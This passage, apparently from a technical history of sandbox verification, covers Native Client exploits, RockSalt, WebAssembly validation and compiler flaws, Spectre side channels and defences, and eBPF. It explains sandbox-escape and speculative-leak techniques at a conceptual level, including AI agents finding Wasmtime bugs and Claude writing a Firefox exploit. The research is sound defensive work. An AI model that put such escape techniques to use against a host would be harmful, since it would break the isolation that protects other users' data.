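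Attackers could also use Native Client without breaking it. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes how a hacker known as Pinkie Pie chained six bugs to take control of Chrome in a Google competition that year. Pinkie Pie used the first bug to load a Native Client module, which then sent malformed data to the less restricted process that controls the graphics chip. The module's instructions stayed inside the inner sandbox throughout, but Rohlf judged that the attack would have been far harder without modules' direct access to graphics commands.

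Rohlf concluded that by 2012 only a small number of bugs had affected the inner sandbox, and that most of the others were in trusted code that handled a module's data. The exception was the version for 64-bit x86 processors, which have no usable segments, so the code had to keep its own addresses in range. One attack on that version worked because the validator relied on an instruction called `bsf` to bring a register into range by overwriting it, but the processor leaves the register unchanged when the instruction's input is zero. In another, an error in the module made 64-bit Windows run one of its own routines, which the validator did not examine, on the module's stack. A second thread could then change the return address while the routine was running.

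Hawkes concluded in 2009 that "the inner sandbox is not yet broken", although two of the bugs his team found let a module run code outside that sandbox. He was distinguishing the design, which held, from its implementation. Dave Aitel, who ran the security firm Immunity, rejected that distinction in a message titled *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw*. Both positions have some support. Google could fix each validator bug with a small change, without changing the rules for 32-bit code. But users run the implementation, and a design that needs a perfect x86 decoder will produce decoder bugs. Yee and colleagues had found critical defects when they first tested the validator on randomly altered programs. Some unusual prefixes made a processor hang until someone switched the machine off and on.

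This was a more serious test than proof-carrying code ever had, but the attackers were mostly researchers whom Google had invited or paid. Native Client had few users, and in 2012 modules came only through Google's store, so criminals had less reason to attack it than to attack Java.

### RockSalt

Greg Morrisett, who had helped to develop the aligned blocks and had judged the contest, told The Register (2011) that Native Client was "pretty robust" but that flaws in the validator were a particular worry. His 2006 paper with McCamant included a machine-checked proof that the technique was safe, but the proof covered only seven instructions and not the checker's code. Joshua Kroll and Drew Dean later found several bugs in that checker's decoder.

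Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built a new validator for 32-bit x86 and proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq (*RockSalt*, 2012). They proved that if the validator accepts a program and the loader sets up the segments properly, with code and data apart, then the segment registers and the bytes of the code do not change during execution. The program therefore reads and writes only its own data and executes only its own code.

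RockSalt sorts instructions into those that do not jump, those that jump to a fixed target, and masked jumps, and it rejects everything else. Each class has a table that recognises its instructions byte by byte, and the largest table has 61 states. Coq generates the tables from a readable description of the instructions, and the proof covers that step too. The core of the checker is about 80 lines of Coq. On a program compiled from 200,000 lines of C, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's validator took 0.90. An earlier verified checker for a similar policy on ARM processors needed two and a half hours for 300 instructions because it constructed a proof for each program, whereas RockSalt needs only one proof, about the checker itself.

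The theorem applies to a real processor only if its model of that processor is accurate. Morrisett and colleagues described the decoding of more than 130 instructions and the effects of more than 70. To test the model, they turned it into a simulator, ran small, randomly generated C programs, and compared the simulator's registers with a real processor's after each instruction. This covered over 10 million instructions in about 60 hours. Because compilers avoid many unusual encodings, the team also generated random instructions directly from the model's grammar.

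The team found one mistake, a single wrong bit in a rare form of the instruction that copies data, when it tried to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions and the proof failed. Testing compiled programs had not revealed the mistake because ordinary compilers almost never use such encodings, but a hostile producer would look for them.

To fit RockSalt's checker into Native Client, the team translated its 80 lines into C by hand but did not verify the translation. They tested it against Google's validator on more than 2,000 random programs, and the results always matched. The model left out floating-point instructions, interrupts and multiple threads. Although the policy fits on one page, the definitions took about 5,000 lines and the proofs another 10,000.

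A proof like this would have exposed Radocea's unmasked call and the missed prefix, because either flaw makes the theorem false. It would not have exposed the service that let a module replace its own code, because the theorem assumes that nothing outside the program changes the code. RockSalt strengthened the part of Native Client that had already been the most reliable, and its proof does not cover the runtime's copying routine, Pepper or the graphics process.

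### Why Google withdrew it

No break in the sandbox ended Native Client. Its main problem was that no other major browser adopted it.

Web pages are supposed to work on any device, but a Native Client module contained instructions for one kind of processor. Developers had to compile separate versions for 32-bit x86, 64-bit x86 and ARM, and a later kind of processor would run none of them. Partly for this reason, Google at first allowed modules only in the Chrome Web Store, not on ordinary web pages.

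Other browser makers had broader objections. In 2011 a Mozilla vice-president, Jay Sullivan, dismissed native programs as black boxes inside a web page and said Mozilla preferred to improve HTML. Håkon Wium Lie, Opera's chief technology officer, expected Native Client to bring complexity and security problems and to draw effort away from the web's common standards. To adopt Native Client, a rival would also have had to support Pepper, a large interface Google designed and kept extending. Rohlf noted in 2012 that only Chrome had implemented it. The flaws Rohlf found in that implementation suggest that implementing Pepper would have been risky as well as laborious, though the rivals' public arguments were mainly about the future of the web.

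Google dealt with the first problem in 2013 by releasing Portable Native Client (PNaCl). The producer shipped a program in an intermediate form, and Chrome translated it into instructions for the user's processor. The validator then checked the result, so the consumer had to trust neither the translator nor the compiler. But PNaCl programs still depended on Pepper, and therefore on Chrome. In the same year Mozilla introduced asm.js, a restricted form of JavaScript that C and C++ compilers could produce. It was slower than native code, but every browser could already run it because it was valid JavaScript.

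In 2015, engineers from Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple began designing a common replacement, WebAssembly. After the four companies had agreed on a first version, Google announced in May 2017 that it would drop PNaCl in favour of WebAssembly. It planned to remove PNaCl from ordinary web pages in early 2018, but gave developers until late 2019 to move. Native Client remained available in Chrome apps until 2022 on Windows, macOS and Linux, and into 2025 on ChromeOS.

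## WebAssembly validation, 2015 to 2026

By the end of 2017, all the major browsers could run WebAssembly, a portable bytecode like Java's. A validator checks each program before it starts. Like Native Client, WebAssembly lets compiled C and C++ programs run on a web page at close to full speed.

Native Client's validator checked the machine code that the processor would execute, so nobody had to trust the compiler. WebAssembly's validator checks portable code, which the browser then compiles for the user's processor and normally runs without checking the compiled result. This brings the compiler back into the trusted computing base, and compiler bugs have repeatedly let valid programs escape the sandbox.

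### Typed stack code

WebAssembly instructions work on a stack, as Java's do. In the first version, every value had one of four types: 32-bit integer (i32), 64-bit integer (i64), 32-bit floating-point number (f32) or 64-bit floating-point number (f64). Each instruction specifies the types of the values it takes from the stack and leaves on it. For example, `i32.add` takes two i32s and leaves one. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) calls this type system "embarrassingly simple". This design paper first appeared in 2017, with Andreas Haas as lead author.

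The validator reads a function from start to end, keeping a list of the types of the values that would be on the stack. The table shows this process for two functions, both declared to return one i32. The accepted one comes from a talk by Conrad Watt of the University of Cambridge, *Adventures in Mechanising and Verifying WebAssembly*.

| Step | Accepted function | Types on the stack afterwards | Rejected function | Types on the stack afterwards |
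|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i32.const 4` | i32 | `i32.const 4` | i32 |
| 2 | `i32.const 2` | i32, i32 | `i64.const 2` | i32, i64 |
| 3 | `i32.const 1` | i32, i32, i32 | `i32.add` | error: needs two i32s |
| 4 | `i32.add` | i32, i32 | | |
| 5 | `i32.add` | i32 | | |

The accepted function ends with a single i32 on the stack, as its type declares, and returns 7. In the rejected one, the top of the stack holds an i64 at `i32.add`, so the validator rejects the whole module, the file that contains the program. The producer could repair the function by inserting `i32.wrap_i64`, which converts an i64 to an i32 by discarding its upper half.

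### Why one pass is enough

Java's original verifier needed repeated sweeps because a jump could go to any instruction. WebAssembly has no arbitrary jumps, and its code consists of nested blocks and loops that each begin by declaring the types they take from the stack and the types they leave. A branch names one of the blocks or loops around it by counting outwards, so `br 0` refers to the innermost. A branch to a block goes to its end, and a branch to a loop goes back to its start. When the validator reaches a branch, it has therefore already read which types must be on the stack at the destination. Local variables keep one type throughout a function, so the validator doesn't have to merge their types where paths meet.

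Suppose one arm of an `if` pushes an i32 and the other pushes an i64. The `if` must declare its result type in advance, so the validator rejects the function at the end of whichever arm doesn't match the declaration. The declaration serves the same purpose as an entry in Java's stack map, and the consumer doesn't need to trust either one because both are checked against the code.

Rossberg and colleagues measured validation at 75 to 150 MB a second on one processor thread. The validator never repeats a pass over the code, so the attack that made Java's verifier run for hours doesn't work against it. WebAssembly also doesn't need Native Client's 32-byte bundles, because its branches refer to blocks rather than addresses.

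### Linear memory and imports

A WebAssembly program keeps its data in a *linear memory*, an array of bytes that can grow in steps of 64 KB. The program's code, the engine's own data and the stack of return addresses are stored elsewhere, and no instruction can address them. To call a function through a pointer, a program gives an index into a table, and the engine checks at run time that the function there has the expected type. If it doesn't, the program *traps*, or stops immediately.

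Validation establishes that a load receives an address of the right type, but the engine has to ensure at run time that the address falls inside the memory. It could compare each address with the size of the memory, but 64-bit processors allow a faster method. In the first version of WebAssembly, an address is the sum of a 32-bit index, which the program computes, and a 32-bit offset, which is fixed in the instruction. Each can be at most 2³² − 1, so the sum is at most 2³³ − 2, just under 8 GB. The engine reserves 8 GB of address space for each memory and marks everything beyond the part in use as inaccessible. Reserving addresses uses no physical memory.

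A memory of one 64 KB page ends at byte 65,535. A load with index 65,532 and offset 8 would read from byte 65,540. That byte is in the inaccessible part, so the processor raises a fault, which the engine turns into a trap. The compiled program needs no added instructions, because every address it can form is either in its own memory or in these *guard pages*.

A module can affect the outside world only through functions it imports, and the host (the browser or other program running it) decides which functions to supply. A module with no imports can only compute. Java applets, by contrast, could call a large trusted library, and most of the exploits came through that library. WebAssembly's validator checks only that a call to an imported function has the right types, so if the host supplies a function that deletes whatever file the module names, a valid module can delete files.

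The guarantee therefore also depends on correct bounds checks or guard pages, a correct compiler and sensible host functions. The model did not cover speculative execution, in which a processor runs code before the tests that guard it have finished.

### Watt's proof and the later standards

Java's verifier started from 20 pages of English, whereas WebAssembly's designers wrote formal rules for validation and execution that fit on two pages, and proved by hand that the rules were sound. According to their theorem, a valid program finishes with values of the declared types, traps, or runs forever, and never reaches a state for which the rules have no next step.

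*Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) repeated the work in the proof assistant Isabelle and found errors in the draft. The statement that every unfinished valid program can take another step had a trivial counterexample. If a program trapped inside certain constructs, no rule allowed the trap to propagate outward, so execution got stuck. Some malformed code containing a return instruction passed the type check although no rule could execute it.

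The most serious error was in the interface to host functions. A host function may change the module's memory and tables, so the soundness theorem requires limits on these changes, and the draft's limits were inadequate. After the working group corrected these errors, Watt completed the proof. The development took about 11,000 lines, of which about 700 stated the specification.

Rossberg and colleagues describe the errors as "a few minor bugs", while Watt says that some made the type system unsound. The two accounts may partly concern different documents, since the original paper did not formally specify the host interface. Either way, the errors were in a written draft. Watt also built a validator and an interpreter and proved them correct. Comparing the interpreter with commercial engines on random programs revealed only crashes in the commercial tools.

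Watt, Rao and colleagues later set out to produce machine-checked soundness proofs for the official version 1.0 of 2019. But the language kept growing, and for each new feature people had to write formal rules, an English version and reference interpreter code by hand. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) describes a tool that generates all three from a single formal source. By then the tool covered all of version 2.0 except the vector instructions, and the interpreter it generated passed all 23,778 applicable official tests.

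Version 2.0 became official in December 2024, almost three years after the groups responsible had finished it. *Wasm 2.0 Completed* (Rossberg, 2025) explains that the working group then switched to updating the standard continuously. In September 2025, Rossberg (2025) announced version 3.0, the first that the group produced with SpecTec. SpecTec keeps the different forms of the standard consistent, but the type system still needs its own soundness proof. The type system is also more complex now, because version 3.0 adds types for garbage-collected data, among other large features.

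Version 3.0 also allows memories with 64-bit addresses. The 8 GB reservation cannot protect these, because a 64-bit index could point anywhere in the host's memory. The compiler has to generate an explicit bounds check instead.

### Bugs inside the sandbox

The sandbox protects the host from the module, but a module's mistakes can still harm the module itself. Rossberg and colleagues accept that a program can "make a mess of the data in its own memory". In 2020 Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed how much damage this can do.

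C compilers for WebAssembly put arrays, constants and dynamically allocated data side by side in linear memory. In an ordinary program, the operating system makes constants read-only and places data at unpredictable addresses. Linear memory has neither protection, so an overflow can overwrite constant strings. The engine keeps return addresses elsewhere, so an attacker cannot overwrite them, but attacks can often succeed without doing so.

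In one demonstration, Lehmann and his colleagues compiled an image library with a known overflow and used it in a web page. A malicious image overwrote text that the module later passed to the page, and the attacker's script ran there. In another, an overflow changed the name of the file a program was about to write. The modules in these attacks came from honest producers, and the engine enforced every rule correctly. The attacker supplied only data and did the damage through functions the host had deliberately given the module.

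### Valid programs, faulty compilers

Wasmtime is a widely used engine for running WebAssembly outside browsers. A flaw in its default compiler, Cranelift, let programs bypass the guard pages until it was fixed in 2023. Suppose a program multiplies an index by 8 before a load. WebAssembly defines the product as a 32-bit number, so a result of 2³² or more wraps round. To save an instruction, Cranelift had the x86 processor do the multiplication as part of the load, but the processor computes the address in 64 bits, where the product does not wrap. This mistranslation let a valid module reach up to about 34 GB from the start of its memory, far beyond the reserved region.

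In the spring of 2026, Wasmtime's developers built a system of several AI agents, based on large language models, to search for such flaws. The agents analysed the source code, then tried to confirm each suspected bug by producing a working example. They found 11 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), a report by the Bytecode Alliance, the non-profit group behind Wasmtime. Together with one flaw that a user had reported, these led to three times as many advisories as in all of 2025.

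Six of the 11 bugs were in compilers, with two in Cranelift and four in Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select explicitly. Three were in code that passes text between components, and the developers thought random testing with invalid text could have found them. The share of compiler bugs was high partly because the team concentrated on code generation and on parts of the engine that bypass the memory-safety rules of Rust, the language Wasmtime is written in.

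Two of the flaws were critical. The one in Cranelift affected ARM64 processors. As Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971* explains, the compiler could generate code that computed an address twice and got different results. The code checked one result against the bounds and then loaded from the other, so a module could pass the check and read or write anywhere in the host's memory. The danger was narrower than the rating suggests, because the bug affected only 64-bit memories on hosts that had switched off a default protection against speculative execution, according to Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language.

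The other critical flaw let a module reach outside its memory when the host used Winch. The developers had a working demonstration on ARM64. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* notes that guard pages did not prevent it. Guard pages had been more useful against a milder Cranelift bug on x86 processors, in which a load read more bytes than it should have. The extra bytes were never visible to the module, and guard pages kept the load from fetching data outside the sandbox. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* therefore advises against disabling them.

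The AI search found nothing new after its second week, but it had not found everything. In October 2026 Wasmtime's maintainers fixed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, both present in versions they had patched in April. Both depended on unusually large programs:

- Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in a function and packs these numbers into a fixed space. In a function with enough values, a number overflowed, and the compiler used the wrong value in its place. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) lists type confusion among the results, on any processor.
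- On ARM64, a branch table with more than about 256,000 destinations made Cranelift generate a jump to the wrong place, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026). The cause was probably distance. At four bytes an entry, such a table takes up about 1 MB, which is as far as an ARM64 conditional branch can reach.

An ordinary compiler rarely produces functions like these, so testing on normal programs would probably never reveal the flaws. A hostile producer can write one deliberately. The maintainers had reported no attacks using the October flaws when The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) appeared later in October. On December 4, 2026, OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) reported another critical flaw, in which jump distances overflowed at the extremes of their range. Wasmtime had published two critical advisories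 before April 2026, and it published at least five in 2026. More intensive searching probably explains at least part of the rise.

Browser engines have had similar problems. Mozilla (2026) credits researchers using Anthropic's Claude with finding a flaw in how Firefox compiled WebAssembly. Anthropic reports that Claude also wrote an exploit for the flaw when given about 350 attempts.

Validators have failed too, though less often. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2024, Manfred Paul exploited a mistake in Chrome's type checking. Chrome limited a module to a million types of its own and used higher numbers as internal codes for built-in types. The check on this limit did not work properly for types declared in groups, a feature that came with garbage collection, one of the additions that have enlarged the original small type system. A module could therefore define a type whose number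 matched an internal code, and use the resulting type confusion to take over the process displaying the page.

### Checking the compiler or its output

Two research projects tried to remove part of the compiler from the trusted computing base. In 2021 Evan Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm, which checks the compiled program, as Native Client's validator did. It reads x86 machine code and tracks what each register can hold, such as the start of the linear memory or a number below 2³². It accepts a load or store only if it can show that the address falls inside the memory or its guard pages, and it checks jumps and stack use in a similar way. The researchers proved their method sound and found that it detected compiler bugs without rejecting correct programs. Fastly, which runs its customers' WebAssembly programs on its servers, used VeriWasm to check the output of its own compiler, Lucet.

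Alexa VanHattum and colleagues checked the compiler instead. Much of Cranelift consists of *lowering rules*, which replace operations in the compiler's intermediate code with processor instructions. Their tool Crocus, presented in 2024, translates a rule into a logical formula and uses an automated solver to look for an input on which the original operation and its replacement give different results. If no such input exists, the rule is correct, provided the descriptions of both are accurate. They verified the rules for WebAssembly 1.0's integer operations on ARM64. Crocus also reproduced three known bugs, including the 2023 multiplication flaw, and found two new ones.

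The AI search found the critical ARM64 flaw of April 2026 in a lowering rule, although researchers had formally verified such rules. According to the Bytecode Alliance, the verification missed the flaw because version 32 of Wasmtime had changed the rules and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the developers updated the model, the verification detected the same bug. They now plan to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules.

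Even an up-to-date model would probably have missed the October flaws, because the compiler packs value numbers and places jumps outside the individual lowering rules. A checker that reads the finished machine code could in principle catch both, because its checks don't depend on how the compiler went wrong. It would need a version for each kind of processor and would have to run again whenever the compiler produced new code.

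### Why it spread

Unlike Native Client, WebAssembly had the support of every major browser maker. Watt calls it the result of a political process as much as a technical one. Portability alone cannot explain its success, because Portable Native Client was also portable but depended on a browser interface called Pepper. WebAssembly's core defined no interface to the browser. A module imports JavaScript functions, which can use the facilities the browser already has.

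This made WebAssembly easy to adopt. The first version had only 171 instructions, and all four browser makers reused their existing optimising compilers for JavaScript. Rossberg and colleagues tested a standard set of numerical programs and found that nearly all ran within twice the time of native code, and seven within 10 per cent of it. The programs were on average a third faster than in asm.js.

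Developers recompiled their C or C++ programs without having to prove anything, and the compiler wrote the types and block declarations. Typed assembly language also had type annotations, but no browser accepted it and it did not spread. The decisive reason for WebAssembly's spread was therefore probably agreement among the browser makers, which was easier to reach because WebAssembly took little work to implement.

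WebAssembly has since spread beyond browsers. *Wanilla* (2025), a paper on detecting information leaks in WebAssembly programs, cites Figma's work on securing plug-ins for its design software and Microsoft's Hyperlight Wasm, a system for running WebAssembly without an operating system. Apple's programming language Swift has officially supported WebAssembly since version 6.2, according to *Swift for Wasm* (2025). Dev Newsletter's *State of WebAssembly 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the network company Akamai bought Fermyon, which makes tools for WebAssembly on servers. Some developers use WebAssembly to confine code written by AI agents.

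Many of these users mostly run their own programs, so a compiler flaw is less dangerous to them. Fastly, however, now uses Wasmtime to run programs that its customers supply. The Hacker News points out that such services face the greatest risk from flaws like those of October, because an attacker only has to submit a module and wait for the host to compile it.

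## What Spectre showed the proofs had left out, from 2018

In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a sandboxed program could read memory outside its sandbox while obeying every rule that a Java verifier, a proof checker or a WebAssembly validator enforces. The attack worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. One example program, written in portable JavaScript, read data from the memory of the browser process running it. The attack needed no browser bug, because the leak came from the way processors save time.

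### Speculative execution and the cache

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory of their own, called a *cache*. They also use *speculative execution*. When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor predicts which way the branch will go, largely from how it went before. It then saves the contents of its registers and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, the processor has saved time; if it was wrong, the processor restores the registers and takes the other path.

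After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results but does not restore the cache. If the discarded instructions read a location in memory, its contents stay in the cache, and the next read of that location is faster. A program that times its own reads can therefore work out what the discarded instructions read. Such an unintended route for information is called a *side channel*. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the program never receives their results.

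Cryptographers had known about timing channels since 1996. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) observes that those channels revealed only facts about computations a program actually performed, so programmers could protect secret keys by hardening the few routines that handled them. But speculative execution can expose anything in the program's address space, including data that no routine is using.

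### A bounds check that comes too late

Suppose a sandboxed program has an array of 16 bytes and a table of 256 widely spaced entries. If *i* is less than 16, the program reads element *i* of the array, then uses that element's value as the number of the table entry to read. Under the language's rules, this step is safe for every *i*. If *i* is 1,000, for example, the check fails and the program reads nothing.

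If the check has passed many times before, the processor predicts that it will pass again. Given an *i* of 1,000, it may run ahead and read a byte far beyond the array, which could belong to another web page. If that byte is 83, the processor then reads entry 83 of the table. When the comparison finishes, the processor discards both results, so the program never receives the number 83. But entry 83 is now in the cache, and the program can find it by timing a read of each entry.

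Necula and Lee's checker would accept a proof that this step is memory-safe. Their rule for branches lets the proof assume that *i* is less than 16 when it shows that the array read is safe. The assumption holds on a machine that finishes each instruction before starting the next. During speculation, the processor performs the read even though the assumption is false.

Necula and Lee deliberately left the pipeline, cache and timing out of their model. They thought a complete description of the Alpha would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust, and that many of its details were irrelevant to tasks like packet filtering. This was reasonable, since every line of the model was part of the trusted computing base. Their theorem still holds for the machine they modeled. They also expected a certified program to behave the same way on a real processor, and the final contents of registers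 and memory do match. But the time each step takes can vary, and their model could not express this.

Speculative execution cannot change the final contents of memory, so a certified packet filter still cannot overwrite the kernel's data. But the rule against reading other users' passwords no longer guarantees that the passwords stay secret.

### Software defences in Chrome

Mcilroy and colleagues worked at Google on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They attacked V8 while trying to defend it, and concluded that on most current processors, most languages with a timer allow a *universal read gadget*, a well-typed procedure that can read any memory address in the process.

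Browser makers first tried to make timing harder by making clocks less precise and disabling shared memory, which a program can use to build its own clock. But Mcilroy and colleagues proved that a program can amplify a timing difference until even a coarse clock can detect it. Their JavaScript attack leaked more than 10 bytes a second using a low-resolution timer.

They also changed the machine code that V8 generates. The table lists the overhead they measured, using the Octane benchmark for every row except the last.

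| Defence | Wrong guesses it addresses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier instruction at every branch | Which way a branch goes | Factor of 2.8 |
| Retpoline, a code sequence that avoids one of the processor's predictors | Where an indirect jump goes | Factor of 1.52 |
| Masking array indexes | Array bounds checks | 10% |
| Masking the address of every read that depends on a check | Bounds checks, type checks and similar branches | 19% |
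| Masking addresses in WebAssembly's linear memory | Reads outside that memory | 10–20% |

Masking here means calculating, without a branch, a number that is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, then multiplying the index by that number. A read that runs ahead of a failed check therefore goes to element 0. Mcilroy and colleagues used a model of a processor that speculates on branches to sketch a proof that the more general form of masking works.

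Processors also guess that a read doesn't depend on an earlier, unfinished write. If both use the same address, the read may get the old value. If the old value was a number the attacker chose and the new one is a pointer, the processor uses the attacker's number as an address in instructions it later discards. The engineers found no effective software defence against this. An engineer also unintentionally removed the masks by adding an optimisation to V8's compiler. Masks never change the result of a correct execution, so an optimiser can treat them as redundant.

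### Separate processes

Chrome shipped some of these defences in 2018, then switched to *site isolation*, which puts pages from different websites in separate operating-system processes. A malicious page may still be able to read all the memory in its own process, but other sites' data is no longer there. Google turned site isolation on for desktop users in mid-2018. In Google's measurements, it increased Chrome's total memory use by 9 to 13 per cent and made pages take at most about 2 per cent longer to start appearing. With site isolation on, Chrome could restore precise timers and remove the masks from V8. Site isolation also helps against ordinary bugs. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser can restrict each process to one site's data and check the messages it sends.

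This makes the processor and the operating system responsible for keeping secrets apart, and both still have flaws. In August 2026 two researchers at MIT got past Intel's and AMD's protections by exploiting the brief interval between when a processor cleans up its predictions and when it uses them. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that they read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, and Intel paid the researchers a bounty.

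In September, the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as an attack on the compilers that generate machine code inside browsers, language runtimes and operating-system kernels. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it can leak the hash (a scrambled form) of a Linux administrator's password within minutes.

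Newer processor designs have the same weakness. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes attacks on chips that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. One attack leaked kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Site isolation blocks the easiest attacks, in which a page reads memory in its own process, but it relies on hardware and kernel defences to stop attacks on other processes or the kernel.

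### Hosts that share a process

Some hosting companies think separate processes use too many resources. Cloudflare Workers runs customers' scripts on servers close to their users, with scripts from as many as 2,000 customers in one process. Cloudflare says giving every script its own process is infeasible at this scale, so it instead removed threads and stopped the clock while a script was computing.

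Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, got around this by using a clock on another machine. Their attack leaked 120 bits an hour, so leaking a 128-bit key would take just over an hour. With Cloudflare, they then built a detector that monitors the processor's performance counters for signs of attack and moves suspicious scripts into separate processes. Detection slowed the system by 2 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.61 per cent of scripts. A false alarm does little harm because the script keeps running. They concluded that, statistically, the method was as secure as giving every script its own process.

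That conclusion did not hold for the version Cloudflare deployed. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) stole a login token from one of their own test scripts on Cloudflare's production servers. They leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate and fast enough to reveal a 128-bit key in about 11 seconds. The detector isolated a script only after it had finished, and Cloudflare's platform let some scripts run for more than 20 hours. The original security argument failed because it assumed that attacks were too slow to steal anything useful before the detector acted.

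Cloudflare says it has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it. It improved the detector and added two barriers, including V8's own sandbox, which replaces many full memory addresses with offsets into a limited region. The 2026 team confirmed that the sandbox stops their attack, but warned that V8 had not yet converted every kind of object and that other variants might still work.

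The other barrier uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that lets a program label regions of memory and control access by label. There are only 16 keys, so some customers must share one. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox*, from September 2025, puts the protection rate at 92 per cent. Cloudflare now offers the same kind of V8 isolation for code that AI agents write. *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing* reports the company's claim that this isolation starts about 100 times faster than containers.

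### Hardening WebAssembly

In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) tried to make shared processes safe by changing Lucet, Fastly's WebAssembly compiler. Guard pages around a linear memory are not enough, because calling a function through WebAssembly's table requires a bounds check, and the processor can speculatively execute the call before that check finishes. A hostile program can also influence the processor's predictions for another customer's program, making that program leak its own secrets. Running the programs in separate processes does not fully prevent this second attack.

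Swivel divides the compiled program into straight-line blocks. Jumps and calls can occur only at the end of a block and must lead to the start of another. Each block masks every memory address it uses. Native Client's bundles worked similarly, but Swivel's rules must also hold on paths the processor takes by mistake.

Attacks through another customer's program require more protection. The faster version of Swivel places each sandbox at a random address and clears one of the processor's predictors when switching between programs. It slowed test programs by at most 10.3 per cent, but only makes these attacks harder. A stricter version aims to eliminate them, and slowed the programs by an average of 47 per cent on existing processors. Another strict version, which uses security features in newer Intel chips, slowed them by an average of 96 per cent. Using barriers to stop speculation made the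 same programs 1.8 to 7.3 times slower.

Disselkoen and colleagues assume that the compiler and runtime are correct, and they exclude attacks that exploit other parts of the processor's memory system. The first assumption looks optimistic, because others later found bugs in Cranelift, the code generator that Swivel uses. *Swivel* tested the defences against working attacks but gave no formal proof. *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing* (2022) formally defined the attacks and concluded that Swivel soundly prevents some but not others.

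### Proofs that include speculation

Memory safety concerns one run of a program at a time. A checker can consider each read or write and ask whether the policy permits it. Confidentiality requires comparing runs. Take two runs with the same public data *p* but different secrets, *s* and *t*. If *Obs* is everything an attacker can observe, the program keeps its secret when

*Obs*(*p*, *s*) = *Obs*(*p*, *t*)

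for every choice of *p*, *s* and *t*. Cryptographers call a program *constant-time* if this holds when the attacker can see which branches it takes and which addresses it uses. In the array example, the secret is the byte beyond the array and *i* is 1,000. Whether the program satisfies the equation depends on the model of the processor:

| Model | Observations if the byte is 83 | Observations if the byte is 12 |
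|---|---|---|
| No speculation | check fails | check fails |
| Speculation | table entry 83, then check fails | table entry 12, then check fails |

The program passes under the first model and fails under the second. A proof of memory safety would not reveal the difference, because the program is allowed to read both table entries. Someone has to state confidentiality as a separate property and prove it in a model that includes speculation.

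Several projects have done this. *dfence* (2026) combines selective barriers in hardware and software with a type system, and proves that programs that pass the type check are constant-time. *VellSSLH* (2026) uses types to decide which memory reads a compiler must protect, with a supporting proof in Rocq. *Triosecuris* (2026) gives a verified defence against attacks that redirect a program's jumps during speculation. *SCHERI* (2026) puts the protection in the processor, using CHERI, a design that attaches access limits to pointers.

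Each of these proofs depends on its model of what a processor can leak, and manufacturers keep many of the relevant details secret. In 2018 Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets to specify what processors may leak. Researchers have since developed *leakage contracts* for this purpose, which are the subject of *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026). A contract states what a processor may reveal while running a program. The program's author can then prove that none of this depends on a secret, and the manufacturer has to show that the chip reveals nothing more. Without such a contract, a consumer can use a certificate of memory safety to stop a program from overwriting other data, but should keep secrets out of that program's process.

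## The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, 2014 to 2026

A web host can keep secrets out of the process that runs untrusted code, but a kernel extension has to run inside the kernel to be useful. Linux has accepted such extensions since December 2014, when version 3.18 introduced eBPF, a much-extended successor to the BSD Packet Filter. Administrators now use eBPF programs to filter packets, trace system calls and enforce security rules.

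Necula and Lee had the producer prove that its packet filter was safe, whereas Linux leaves that work to the kernel. The producer sends only bytecode, and an analyser in the kernel, the *verifier*, must establish that the program accesses only permitted memory and always finishes. The kernel normally compiles an accepted program to machine code and runs it with few further checks.

### Ranges and known bits

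The verifier starts at the first instruction and follows one path at a time. It records whether each register holds a pointer or a number. It describes each number by a range and by a list of bits, each marked 0, 1 or unknown.

Suppose a program uses a byte from a packet to pick one of eight entries in a table. Each entry is 8 bytes, so the table is 64 bytes. In the known bits below, *x* stands for an unknown bit, and all higher bits are 0.

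| Instruction | Range afterwards | Lowest eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| read a byte into r1 | 0 to 255 | xxxxxxxx |
| r1 = r1 AND 7 | 0 to 7 | 00000xxx |
| r1 = r1 × 8 | 0 to 56 | 00xxx000 |
| read 8 bytes at table + r1 | | |

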